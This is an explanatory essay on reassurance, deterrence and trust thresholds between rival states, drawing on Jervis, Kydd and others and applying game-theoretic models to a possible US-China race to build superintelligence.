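# Reassurance and deterrence between AI rivals when intentions are unknown

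## Two kinds of rival and two ways to misjudge them

Reassurance and deterrence are the two main ways a state can try to stay safe from a rival. Reassurance means trying to convince the rival that the state does not intend to attack or dominate it, for instance by not building a weapon or by opening a base to inspectors. Deterrence means preventing the rival from doing something by making it expect to end up worse off if it does. The two conflict because the weapons that make a state's threats believable also make the state look dangerous. Which one a state should rely on more depends largely on what the rival wants, which governments seldom know with much confidence.

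Scholars of international relations usually sort rivals into two types. A security seeker would rather cooperate with a cooperating rival than exploit it. A greedy state would exploit a cooperating rival even if it felt safe. Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, preferred "greedy" to the more common "expansionist" because fear, as well as a desire for what others have, can lead a state to expand. A frightened security seeker might seize a buffer zone, or even start a war if it sees no safer course.

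### The security dilemma

Two security seekers can still become enemies because of the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another state less safe. John Herz coined the term in 1950, according to the Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the ‘Security Dilemma’?* (2022). No higher authority enforces agreements between states, so each has to protect itself, and the means of protection can often also be used to attack.

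In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) contrasted this with private life, where a householder can put bars on the windows and alarm only burglars. Britain had no such option before the First World War. It needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy that size could also raid a rival's coast, stop its trade and cut off its colonies. When Germany began to build a powerful fleet, the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring Britain closer to Berlin. Jervis judged the British position half correct. Germany did mean its fleet as an instrument against Britain, but the Royal Navy had long been able to threaten German trade and colonies, whatever London intended.

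### The spiral model and the deterrence model

Robert Jervis's 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* sets out the two standard accounts of how governments mishandle a rival.

In the spiral model, conflict grows when one state is firm with another that is only afraid. The first government threatens or arms, expecting its rival to back down. The rival takes this as a sign of hostile plans and arms in turn, or widens its own aims. The first government then decides that its measures were too mild and applies stronger ones. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a 2017 course handout on Jervis's chapter, attributes the error partly to ordinary psychology. Leaders underrate how aggressive their own conduct looks, believe that circumstances forced it on them, and assume that the other side knows this, so they interpret a hostile reaction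 as malice.

Richard Perle, then an aide to Senator Henry Jackson and later an assistant secretary of defense, argued that the United States should arm when in doubt about Soviet intentions. If the Soviets were aggressive, the country would need the weapons, and if they were not, it would merely have wasted some money. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, cited this reasoning as typical of leaders who cannot imagine that anyone fears them. It omits the risk, which the spiral model includes, that the weapons may turn a harmless rival into a dangerous one.

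In the deterrence model, by contrast, conflict grows out of softness toward a greedy state. A government appeases a dissatisfied rival by conceding something of value in the hope that it will stop demanding more. The rival concludes that its threats worked and makes a larger demand. If the government then sets a limit, the rival may doubt it and cross it, starting a war that neither side planned. As the MIT handout points out, this sequence requires two misjudgments, first by the appeaser about the rival and later by the rival about the appeaser.

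Glaser warned against confusing the deterrence model with deterrence theory as a whole. The general theory includes few assumptions about how greedy the rival is or how it will interpret a concession. The model assumes that the rival is very greedy, has few interests in common with the defender, and treats a concession on one issue as a sign of weakness on others. It also assumes that the rival knows the defender has no aggressive aims against it. This last assumption matters because a state that already knows it is safe is unlikely to respond to threats by arming out of fear.

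The table sets the rival's true type against the policy that a government chooses.

| | Firm policy: threats and arms | Soft policy: restraint and concessions |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival is a security seeker** | Mistake: fear drives the rival to arm, and a spiral begins (1914) | Works: the rival feels safer and can cooperate |
| **Rival is a greedy state** | Works: the rival expects to lose and holds back | Mistake: the rival takes the concession and pushes further (1938) |

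The standard example of misplaced firmness is 1914. On this reading, Europe's powers armed and mobilised out of fear of one another until they were at war. For misplaced softness, it is 1938, when Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia and he soon took more.

The policy that works under one model backfires under the other. Conciliation would calm a frightened state but embolden a greedy one, while threats would restrain a greedy state but frighten a security seeker. In some cases either policy would succeed, and in others both would fail. The choice matters most when one policy would work and the other would make things worse.

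Jervis thought that the two models only approximate the wars that inspired them. Historians still dispute whether Germany sought to dominate Europe before 1914. Glaser added that proof that Germany wanted war would not refute the spiral interpretation, because insecurity might have led Germany to want it. The models do capture the structure of a recurring argument. Jervis observed that people who call for firmness and people who call for conciliation often agree about how each policy would work against each kind of rival, but disagree about which kind they face.

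### What each type of state prefers

Game theory defines the two types more exactly. Suppose each of two states must either cooperate, say by limiting its arms, or defect by building them. The types rank the four possible outcomes differently.

A security seeker has the preferences of a player in the stag hunt, a game that goes back to Rousseau. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they trap a stag and eat well. If one runs off after a rabbit, he eats rabbit and the others go hungry. Everyone likes stag best, so nobody gains by leaving while the others stay. A greedy state has the preferences of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does best by defecting while the other cooperates. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, attached simple payoffs to the two rankings, shown here in brackets.

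| Outcome, from one state's point of view | Security seeker (stag hunt) | Greedy state (prisoner's dilemma) |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | Best (2) | Second (1) |
| It defects while the rival cooperates | Second (1) | Best (2) |
| Both defect | Third (0) | Third (0) |
| It cooperates while the rival defects | Worst (−1) | Worst (−1) |

The columns differ only in their top two rows, but they lead to quite different behaviour. A greedy state gets 2 rather than 1 by defecting against a cooperator, and 0 rather than −1 by defecting against a defector, so in a single round it will defect whatever it expects the rival to do. A security seeker does better by cooperating with a cooperator (2 rather than 1) and by defecting against a defector (0 rather than −1), so its choice depends on what it expects the rival to do. Two security seekers can therefore both defect, although each would have preferred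 joint restraint. A security seeker also has to care about the rival's type, because when it meets a greedy state, the only stable outcome is that both defect.

Officials have drawn up such rankings themselves. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on a possible railway race with Russia near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author reasoned that Britain would gain a considerable defensive advantage if it built alone, would spend a good deal of money and be no better off if both built, and would be much worse off if Russia built alone. He recommended building. He never mentioned that neither country might build, the outcome a security seeker should like best.

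Dividing rivals into two types is a simplification. Glaser treats greed and insecurity as separate qualities, each a matter of degree, so a state can be both greedy and insecure, and then neither reassurance nor deterrence alone fits. The MIT handout notes that some aggressors do not know they are aggressors, and that appeasing them may be safer because they are less likely to take a concession as proof that their bluff has worked. Some security seekers also cannot be satisfied. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, gives the case of two states that each feel secure only with the larger army, so no agreement can make both feel secure even if safety is all they want.

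### Why intentions are hard to know

A government cannot observe its rival's type directly, because intentions exist in the minds of a few leaders and in papers that foreigners do not see. During the Eastern crisis of the 1870s, Disraeli's government greatly exaggerated Russian ambitions. One historian thought that even the government's most suspicious minister would have relaxed if he could have read the tsar's telegrams to his ambassador. Jervis pointed out that if the Russians had known that the British were reading the telegrams, they could have written them to deceive, and the telegrams would have proved nothing.

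Conduct is easier to observe but hard to interpret, since the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or from fear of loss. Even when two rivals seem to be frightening each other into war, the escalation may have another cause. Jervis argued that the rising tension between the United States and Japan through the 1930s, up to the American oil embargo and the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, mostly revealed a conflict that already existed. In his account, Japan would sooner risk defeat than give up its dominance of China, and the United States would sooner fight than accept that dominance.

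A greedy state also has good reason to hide its greed. If the stakes are small now but will grow, it can behave well to win its rival's trust and exploit that trust later. For the same reason, a polite answer to a direct question about its intentions is weak evidence, though governments have been desperate enough to ask. The United States asked Stalin about his intentions shortly after the Second World War, and British officials often discussed asking Hitler about his.

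Intentions also change, because leaders can change their minds, lose power or discover new opportunities, and no government can bind its successors. A state that correctly identifies its rival as a security seeker today therefore has only limited knowledge of what that rival will want in ten years.

Scholars disagree about how much uncertainty this leaves. Offensive realists hold that states can almost never be confident of each other's intentions and must act as if the worst were true. The Belfer Center's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* argues similarly that because neither country can be sure the other is peaceful, each strengthens its forces and alliances, and the other responds. Critics answer that assuming the worst is also risky, since it guarantees hostility with a rival that might have been harmless. In *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2015), Glaser,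 Kydd and colleagues replied to Sebastian Rosato, who had called the intentions of great powers inscrutable.

Jervis concluded in 1988 that a government that cannot remove its uncertainty about a rival should look for policies that do not end in disaster if its guess is wrong. Its deterrence should not set off a spiral if the rival turns out to be afraid, and its conciliation should not invite an attack if the rival turns out to be greedy. He admitted that nobody in government or academia had fully worked out how to do this.

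### The AI case

The same problem now arises over artificial intelligence. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, and compute means the chips, data centres and power used to train and run AI systems. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) defines superintelligence as AI that vastly exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. Some writers expect the first state that builds it to gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose terms that the rival can no longer resist. Katzke and Futerman argue that the leader's military capability would have to grow very suddenly, because during a slow rise other states could keep pace or intervene, and that the leader would have to be able to disable a rival's nuclear retaliation. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International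 Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), doubts that AI can disable nuclear retaliation, because nobody can rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions and the defender can use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or deliver them by other routes. Karl Mueller, in the same volume, stresses that beliefs matter as much as the facts, because leaders who wrongly think that a rival is close to such a capability may still attack to prevent it.

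The United States and China are the usual pair in this debate because a superintelligence project would need AI laboratories, data centres and chip plants on a scale that few states command. Officials in Washington cannot be sure whether China wants AI for its own protection or for dominance. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, notes that the standard advice, to build up military advantages and show resolve, suits a greedy China much better than an insecure one. Officials in Beijing cannot be sure of American motives either. Katzke and Futerman cite a call by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which a Chinese reader could take as a defensive plan or as a threat. Assuming that both states put survival first, Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race resembles a stag hunt, in which each state would prefer joint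 restraint and races only because it expects the other to. A greedy state would prefer winning the race alone to mutual restraint, unless it thought superintelligence was too dangerous to its own builder.

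## How much trust a state needs before it can cooperate

A security seeker's choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to cooperate. The political scientist Andrew Kydd gave this idea its standard mathematical form in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997), a 2000 article and his 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. Kydd defines trust as one state's estimate of the probability that the other would rather return its cooperation than exploit it, so a government can trust a rival it dislikes.

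Let R be a state's payoff when both sides cooperate, T its payoff when it exploits a cooperating rival, P its payoff when both compete, and S its payoff when it cooperates and the rival exploits it. If the rival cooperates with probability p, the two options are worth, on average:

- cooperating: pR + (1 − p)S
- defecting: pT + (1 − p)P

Cooperating is at least as good when p(R − T) ≥ (1 − p)(P − S), which rearranges to

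p ≥ (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

The right-hand side is the trust threshold. R − T is what a state loses by defecting against a rival that would have cooperated, and P − S is what it loses by cooperating with a rival that defects. The larger the second loss is relative to the first, the more trust the state needs. With the payoffs that Yoder and Haynes gave the security seeker (2, 1, 0 and −1), both losses equal 1 and the threshold is one half.

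The formula applies only to security seekers. For a greedy state, T is larger than R, so no amount of trust makes cooperation its better choice.

### Three illustrations

The payoffs below are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Illustration | R | T | P | S | Cost of needless hostility (R − T) | Cost of misplaced trust (P − S) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rivalry | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 |
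| Exploitation is decisive | 4 | 3 | 2 | −10 | 1 | 12 | 0.92 |
| Exploitation is decisive and racing is dangerous | 4 | 0 | −5 | −10 | 4 | 5 | 0.56 |

In the ordinary rivalry, a state that trusts wrongly suffers a setback and recovers. It loses twice as much as it would by being needlessly hostile, so to cooperate, it needs odds of at least two to one that the rival will too.

In the next row, a rival that defects alone gains a decisive advantage, and S drops from 0 to −10. The state now needs odds of twelve to one, or about 92 percent, before it will cooperate. A state that is 85 percent sure of its rival would therefore cooperate in the ordinary rivalry but compete here, even though neither side has become greedier. As S falls without limit, the threshold approaches certainty, which is close to the offensive realists' rule of assuming the worst.

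In the last row, competing is dangerous, perhaps because hurried builders may lose control of the technology or provoke a war. Racing alone (T) is now worth 0 instead of 3, and racing together (P) is worth −5 instead of 2. The lower T by itself would reduce the threshold from 0.92 to 0.75, because exploiting a restrained rival is now much less attractive than joint restraint. The lower P by itself would reduce it to 0.83, because racing no longer gives much protection against the outcome the state fears most. Together they reduce it to 0.56. Good detection can also lower the threshold, by exposing a defector before it has done its full harm.

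### When each side doubts the other's trust

The threshold applies to p, the chance that the rival will cooperate. This is lower than the chance that the rival is a security seeker, because a security seeker will also defect if it distrusts the other side. Suppose two security seekers each have a threshold of 0.67, and each is 80 percent sure that the other is a security seeker. If each also thinks there is a one-in-four chance that a security-seeking rival distrusts it, p is 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.6. This is below the threshold, so both defect, although each correctly thinks the other is probably a security seeker.

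Kydd included this second doubt in his 1997 model. Each state gathers intelligence about the other, which is sometimes wrong, and neither knows what the other has found. Some security seekers are therefore trusting and others fearful. In one equilibrium, trusting security seekers don't build arms, but fearful ones and greedy states do. If a rival is as likely to be greedy as not, and half of all security seekers are fearful, seeing the rival build raises the chance that it is greedy from one half to two thirds. The observer is right to become more suspicious even if the rival was only afraid. Spirals can therefore occur in Kydd's model even when governments are rational, whereas Jervis had attributed them partly to psychological error.

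Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, analyse a similar game and find that both states compete if either thinks the other sufficiently likely to be hostile. The distrustful state competes out of fear, and the other competes because it foresees this. They also describe the trouble that arises when a state does not know how its rival has interpreted its past conduct. When Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, most Americans saw the visit as consistent with the status quo, while China saw it as a significant escalation. In the same year, China's defence minister said that his country would "fight to the very end" if Taiwan seceded. Americans took that as an escalation, but China maintained that it had only restated its position.

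Scholars disagree about how often security seekers end up in conflict this way. Kydd concluded that such cases probably make up a small share of conflicts, especially as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky accept this for a single encounter but not for a long relationship. If a state cannot tell when its rival has misread one of its moves, one misreading can start a long conflict. The chance of such a conflict can remain substantial even when misreadings are very rare.

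*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) reaches a more extreme result. Its states differ by degrees in their propensity to arm. Nearly all of them like mutual restraint best, but there is a small chance that a state will arm whatever its rival does. That chance leads states that were almost indifferent to arm as well. Slightly more peaceable states then face a greater risk and arm too, and so on. The paper's 2001 version concludes that an arbitrarily small chance of facing a committed armer can make an arms race certain, but that if committed armers are rare enough and the two states can talk beforehand, the probability of a race can fall almost to zero. These models show that fear alone can produce a race, but not how many real races began that way.

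### Is the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma?

Katzke and Futerman describe the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that if these assumptions hold, racing is extremely dangerous.

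A rival that expects a state's AI project to give that state a decisive advantage has reason to attack its data centres and chip plants before the project is finished. The rival might not attack if it didn't know about the project, but Katzke and Futerman doubt that a state could hide anything so large. It also might not attack if it expected to win the race itself, but then the race would be close and the leader would have no time to spare for safety. The builders might also lose control of the system, since a leap large enough to defeat every existing military would probably come too fast for methods of control to keep up. If they did keep control, the few people in charge would have power over their own country as well as foreign ones. Katzke and Futerman conclude that even the winner would probably do worse than it would under joint restraint.

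Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race (P) and 0 for restraint that the rival exploits (S). (Their table matches their text only if the column player's payoff comes first.) The threshold is then 1/9, or about 0.11, so a state could hold back even if it thought its rival would probably race. But this depends on S being only one point below P, and they rank being at an adversary's mercy as a worst case. The threshold rises to 0.58 if S is −10 and to 0.93 if S is −100. To keep it low, they need a mutual race to be nearly as bad as losing one.

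AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a short version of the paper, adds that the worse the consequences of racing, the more states will tolerate imperfect verification. This is true if the danger makes winning less attractive, or makes a mutual race almost as bad as defeat. But a rival that races alone can also lose control of its system, which would harm the restrained state too. If the danger lowers the payoffs from a mutual race (P) and from restraint while the rival races (S) by the same amount, and leaves the payoff from racing alone (T) unchanged, a state needs as much trust to cooperate as it did before.

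The threshold can be demanding, as one of Katzke and Futerman's examples shows. The United States is about to build superintelligence and is 90 percent confident of controlling it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. The example treats those two outcomes as equally bad. The risk of the worst outcome is therefore 10 percent if the United States builds and 20 percent if it holds back, so a state that puts survival first builds. It would need to be 90 percent sure that China would hold back before doing so itself.

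People who favour racing often want to win for what victory would make possible, as well as to avoid defeat. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that states with superintelligence would "wield complete dominance" over states without it. Mateusz, writing for the research organisation Convergence Analysis, separates claims that the case for racing usually combines. One is that American dominance would be good, and another is that racing is the best way for the United States to ensure that its values prevail, even if its rivals react. Advocates often add that China would race anyway.

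The claim about China is about p, and evidence about Chinese plans could settle it. Mateusz found in early 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party had stated no clear view on seeking such dominance and seemed mostly interested in particular applications of AI. But that evidence can't settle a disagreement with someone who thinks winning would be better than joint restraint, because that disagreement is about whether T is larger than R.

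The trust a state needs, T, depends on how good a controlled victory would be and how likely control is. If catastrophe is worth 0, mutual restraint 1 and a controlled victory W, and control succeeds with probability c, then racing alone is worth cW. The race is a trust dilemma for the state only if cW is less than 1. A government that is 90 percent confident of control prefers joint restraint as long as it values victory at less than about 1.11. If it values victory at 1.25, racing alone is worth 1.125, and it will race however much it trusts its rival. If its confidence in control then falls to 50 percent, racing alone is worth only 0.625, and it prefers restraint. The chance of war lowers the value of racing further. A critic whom Mateusz quotes takes the opposite extreme view, calling the contest a "suicide race" in which both sides lose massively if either one finishes.

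Mateusz also doubts that victory would be decisive, noting that the United States failed to impose its will in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq despite being far stronger. If he is right, a state has less to gain from winning and less to fear from losing, and both reduce the trust it needs before it can cooperate.

Katzke and Futerman seem too optimistic in suggesting that two states could build enough trust by showing each other that they are reliably rational. In a trust dilemma, a mutual race is a stable outcome as well as mutual cooperation, so a rational state will race if it doubts that its rival trusts it. Each state also has to know that the other ranks the payoffs the same way. Acharya and Ramsay model states that are slightly unsure whether they are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, and present the result as support for offensive realism. Yoder and Haynes object that the model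 allows only talk that requires no sacrifice, and leaves out actions that require enough sacrifice to reveal intentions.

### What rivals know about each other's capabilities

The harm from a mutual race depends partly on how much safety the racers give up. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states competing to build a powerful and dangerous military technology. Each starts with some research capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and each unit of safety reduces its performance in the race by one unit. The winner's safety level is the probability that the technology works without a disaster, which would ruin both states. Each state values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and its rival's safe victory at less than 1, by an amount that depends on the "enmity" between them.

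The model varies how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. More decisive races are usually more dangerous because cutting a few corners improves a state's chance of winning by more. The effect of information also depends on decisiveness. When capabilities are public, two states that are far apart can both be careful, while two that are close cut safety drastically. In the most decisive race possible, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.9, a leader that is 0.09 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.1 and so accepts a 90 percent chance of disaster, while a leader that is 0.9 ahead takes no risk.

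When each state knows only its own capability, strong states are careful because they expect to be ahead, and most of the danger comes from weak states that gamble. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness about capabilities is safer than secrecy in most races but more dangerous in highly decisive ones between bitter rivals.

The paper illustrates the model with Cold War cases. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, hoping that the Americans would give up the race. He offered no proof, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviets were far ahead, so the United States built faster. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, also in 1957, did prove a Soviet capability. It showed that the two countries were close, and the United States sped up its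 own satellite programme. The cases fit the model loosely. The missile build-up was mainly a contest over numbers, whereas the model is about accidents in developing something new.

The model also gives neither state the option of staying out, so it cannot show when restraint is possible. It does describe P, the payoff from a mutual race, which is worst when bitter rivals know that they are close and a small lead will settle the outcome. A low P makes restraint easier to choose, but a state that held back alone would also be most likely to lose in such a decisive race.

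## How a concession can show that a state is not aggressive

A security seeker that trusts its rival too little to cooperate may still be able to learn more about it. A concession is better evidence than a promise if a greedy state would have had to give up too much to make it. Scholars call such a concession a costly signal. A state might cut its army, pass up an easy conquest or buy weapons that are useful mainly for defence. Any of these would be a greater sacrifice for a state that planned to attack than for one that did not.

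### Kydd's reassurance game

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), Kydd worked out when such signals succeed, using Mikhail Gorbachev's Soviet Union as his example. He developed the model in his 2005 book. Two states interact over two rounds. Each knows its own type but has only an estimate, t, of the probability that the other is a security seeker. In the opening round, both simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each then sees what the other did, revises its estimate and chooses again in the main round. The opening round has the same payoffs as the main round, multiplied by a factor α, so if α is 0.2, the opening round has a fifth as much at stake as the main round. Kydd suggested that the opening round could be a trade treaty and the main round a security treaty.

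Yoder and Haynes list four equilibria, which depend on how much the states trust each other at the start and how much the opening round matters.

| Equilibrium | When it occurs | Opening round | Main round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separating | Low trust, middling stakes | Only security seekers cooperate | Security seekers cooperate with rivals that cooperated before |
| Pooling on cooperation | High trust, low stakes | Both types cooperate | Security seekers cooperate and greedy states exploit them |
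| Pooling on competition | Low trust, high stakes | Both types defect | Both types defect |
| Mixed | Low trust, low stakes | Security seekers cooperate, and greedy states sometimes do | Security seekers sometimes cooperate, and greedy states defect |

In the separating equilibrium, cooperation in the opening round proves that a state is a security seeker. The payoffs that Yoder and Haynes use (2, 1, 0 and −1) make it possible to calculate when this happens. Suppose that only security seekers concede, and that a state which does not concede gets no cooperation later. The two types then face these choices:

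- A security seeker gets α(3t − 1) + 2t by conceding and αt by holding back, so it concedes if α(1 − 2t) ≤ 2t.
- A greedy state gets α(2t − 1) + 2t by conceding and 2αt by holding back, so it holds back if α ≥ 2t.

When t is below one half, both conditions hold if α lies between 2t and 2t/(1 − 2t).

| Initial trust (t) | Smallest α at which greedy states hold back | Largest α that security seekers will risk |
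|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

As long as trust is not zero, some size of opening round works, though more distrustful states have to start smaller.

Kydd's central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are willing to take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy states are. This is always true in his game. Both types lose the same amount if they cooperate and the rival defects, but an untrustworthy state that cooperates also gives up the chance to exploit a cooperative rival, which a trustworthy state does not want to do.

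The result shows only that reassurance is possible, because universal defection remains an equilibrium at every level of trust, as it does in a single round. Kydd sets this equilibrium aside as unrealistic for states that trust each other enough to do better by cooperating.

### How large the concession has to be

A simpler example, with invented numbers, involves only the size of the concession. A security seeker that makes a concession of size x loses x. A greedy state loses 2x, because it wanted to use the capability in an attack. Winning the rival's trust is worth 2 to the security seeker, which gains a partner, and 3 to the greedy state, which gains a victim.

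The security seeker will make a concession of size x if x is less than 2. The greedy state will imitate it if 2x is less than 3, that is, if x is less than 1.5. Only a concession between 1.5 and 2 shows that a state is a security seeker, because both types would make a smaller one and neither would make a larger one.

If exploiting the rival's trust is instead worth 5, the greedy state will imitate any concession up to 2.5, but the security seeker still will not concede more than 2. The security seeker therefore cannot prove its honesty with a concession, because the greedy state would imitate any concession it is willing to make.

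More generally, suppose the greedy state values trust at V and loses k times as much as a security seeker from the same concession. The concession can separate the two types only if the security seeker loses more than V/k by making it. If trust would help the greedy state gain a decisive advantage, V might be 20. If the greedy state loses only twice as much from the concession, the security seeker would then have to lose more than 10, five times what it would accept. A state that hopes to gain a decisive advantage will sacrifice a great deal to keep its rival passive, so its rival should learn very little from ordinary gestures of goodwill.

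Separation is easier when the concession does much more damage to an attempt at dominance than to a state's safety. If k were 12, a concession of 1.7 would be enough even with V at 20. Making exploitation likely to fail also helps, because it reduces V. The security seeker may also value trust more than 2 if the alternative is a dangerous race. If it valued trust at 12, it would make the concession of at least 10 that separation requires when k is 2.

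In Kydd's game, by contrast, a suitable concession always exists, because the opening round is a smaller version of the main round. If exploitation is very profitable in the main round, it is proportionally profitable in the opening round too, so a greedy state gives up something comparable when it holds back. A decisive advantage may have no smaller version. Suppose that exploiting the rival in the main round is worth G to a greedy state instead of 2, while the opening round stays the same. The smallest α that deters imitation rises from 2t to Gt, but the largest that a security seeker will risk does not change. A separating concession now exists only if G is less than 2/(1 − 2t). At a trust of 0.2, that limit is 3.3. If G is 10, the states must already trust each other at more than 0.4, and the opening round must matter over four times as much as the main round's ordinary stakes, so they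 can no longer start with a small concession.

### Deceptive restraint

In the equilibrium of Kydd's game in which both types cooperate at first, the greedy state practises deceptive restraint, conceding a little now to exploit greater trust later. Suppose trust is 0.8 and the opening round matters a fifth as much as the main one. A greedy state that grabs what it can at once expects to gain 0.4 and then faces a wary rival. If it cooperates first, it gains 0.2 in the opening round and expects 1.6 in the main round, when it exploits any security seeker it has met. The rival should keep its trust at 0.8 after seeing this cooperation, since either type would have cooperated.

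Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that restraint is especially hard to interpret in a state whose power is growing. While it is weak, the state has to behave well towards stronger ones whatever its aims, and it risks its own rise by revealing hostile aims too early. In the early 2000s, for example, China had shown little sign of wanting to overturn the international order. American observers could not tell whether it was content with that order or waiting to challenge it, because cooperation kept its economy growing and spared it from containment in either case. The United States hedged by competing with China but did not go to war to stop its rise.

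Yoder notes that in models of reassurance, the states with the most extreme aims tend to reveal them at once, because they would rather fight for what they want now than wait. The states that deceive are greedy enough to exploit a rival but patient enough to do it later.

Yoder describes two ways a declining state can learn more from a rising rival's behaviour. It can apply a limited amount of containment whatever the rival does, so that the rival gains less by behaving well. It can also withdraw from a region and watch what the rival does with its new freedom. Both have drawbacks if the rival turns out to be harmless, and the drawbacks of withdrawal are greater if it does not.

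### Why rewarding every concession hides intentions

Governments often try to encourage a rival to cooperate by answering each concession with one of their own. *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* (2024) finds that this makes the rival's concessions less informative. The more reliably a state rewards cooperation, the more reason a hostile rival has to cooperate, so cooperation is weaker evidence of good intentions. If the state rewards cooperation less, it learns more from the concessions it does see, but it loses immediate cooperation from a hostile rival.

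In the earlier example, trust is worth 3 to a greedy state, which would lose 3.2 by making a concession of 1.6, so a concession of that size separates the types. Suppose the other side now rewards any concession with an immediate benefit worth 0.5. The greedy state's net loss falls to 2.7, and it concedes too. The state that offered the reward gets its concession but can no longer tell from it whether the other state is greedy. It would need a concession larger than 1.75 to tell the types apart.

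The better policy depends on when the danger comes. If a rival could do serious harm this year, a government may reasonably make concessions to secure its good behaviour without finding out what it wants. Finding out matters more if the greatest danger lies years ahead, as it would with a technology that is not yet decisive. The 2024 article illustrates its argument with British foreign policy before the First World War and draws implications for American policy towards China.

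### Why honest states hesitate

Deception is easier because honest states are often unwilling to make large concessions. Yoder contrasts reassurance with threats. A leader who means to fight risks little by publicly staking his reputation on it, since he does not expect to back down. Few gestures of peace are as safe for an honest state. A state that cuts its army becomes weaker against all its enemies, including any it was not trying to reassure. An arms agreement is convincing only if it favours the other side, because a greedy state would also sign one that favoured itself. Buying only defensive weapons leaves a state less secure if offensive ones would give more protection for the money.

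The other side may also misread the motive behind a concession or a refusal to concede. Yoder gives the example of China's claims in the South China Sea. China may want natural resources, or the islands may matter to its national identity, and neither motive need worry the United States much. It may instead want regional military power or control of trade routes, which would be much more threatening. China has reason to say its motives are the less threatening ones, whatever they really are. Hostile behaviour can also mislead. The United States quarrelled with Britain over the Western Hemisphere in the late nineteenth century, but after the United States got its way there, the two countries' wider aims turned out to be largely compatible.

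Domestic policy can avoid part of this problem. How much a state gains or loses from cutting its arms depends heavily on whether its rival does the same, but most of the benefits and drawbacks of freeing political prisoners or opening the economy do not depend on the rival. A security seeker that wants such a reform for its own sake can therefore start with a large change even when it is almost sure that the rival is hostile, whereas in Kydd's game it would have to start with a small one. Gorbachev had begun to free dissidents and loosen censorship before he signed his first major arms treaty with the United States in 1987.

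Illiberal domestic policies can also serve as a signal. When Park Chung-hee seized power in South Korea in May 1961, American officials could not rule out that he was a communist agent. They held back their support at first, while his government suppressed communists and began an authoritarian programme of economic reform. By the end of the year, President Kennedy had received him at the White House. The repression gave American officials evidence about whether Park would side with them against communism, which was what they most wanted to know.

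Domestic choices are evidence of a government's intentions only if a hostile government would choose differently, and the link between foreign aims and domestic policy is often weak. A government can open its economy to pay for a larger army. Kydd once suggested that leaders could commit themselves to peace by publicly supporting a pacifist ideology, so that voters would punish them for aggression. Yoder replies that this commitment would also hamper them against other enemies, and that many voters are hawkish and would not punish a leader for abandoning a concession to a rival.

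### Can one great power know another's intentions?

John Mearsheimer, a leading offensive realist, thinks that no signal can establish whether a state is aggressive. In an interview published in *Conversations in International Relations* (2006), he called the future intentions of other states "simply unknowable". He granted that a state could in theory prove its good intentions by building only defensive weapons, but thought that in practice nobody could reliably tell them from offensive ones. He also denied that Gorbachev had managed to signal benign intentions, and attributed the change in relations to the Soviet collapse. He said that evidence that states can communicate their intentions to each other would deal his theory "a mortal blow".

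Sebastian Rosato has made the most detailed case for this view. In his Belfer Center brief on the United States and China, he argues that great powers seldom disarm enough to prove anything, because doing so would leave them vulnerable and make them seem to lack resolve. They also need a mixture of weapons for their many military tasks, so they cannot choose weapons for the impression they make. Delegates to the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 could not agree on which weapons were offensive. Joining an international institution proves little when the institution cannot punish a powerful member. Peaceful states may also hide their intentions, or pretend to be aggressive, to frighten off predators. Rosato adds that even knowing a rival wants only security would not be enough, because the rival might plan to become secure by eliminating its own rivals.

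Rosato argues in *Intentions in Great Power Politics* that mistrust persisted even between Britain and the United States during their rapprochement around 1900, and between the superpowers as the Cold War ended.

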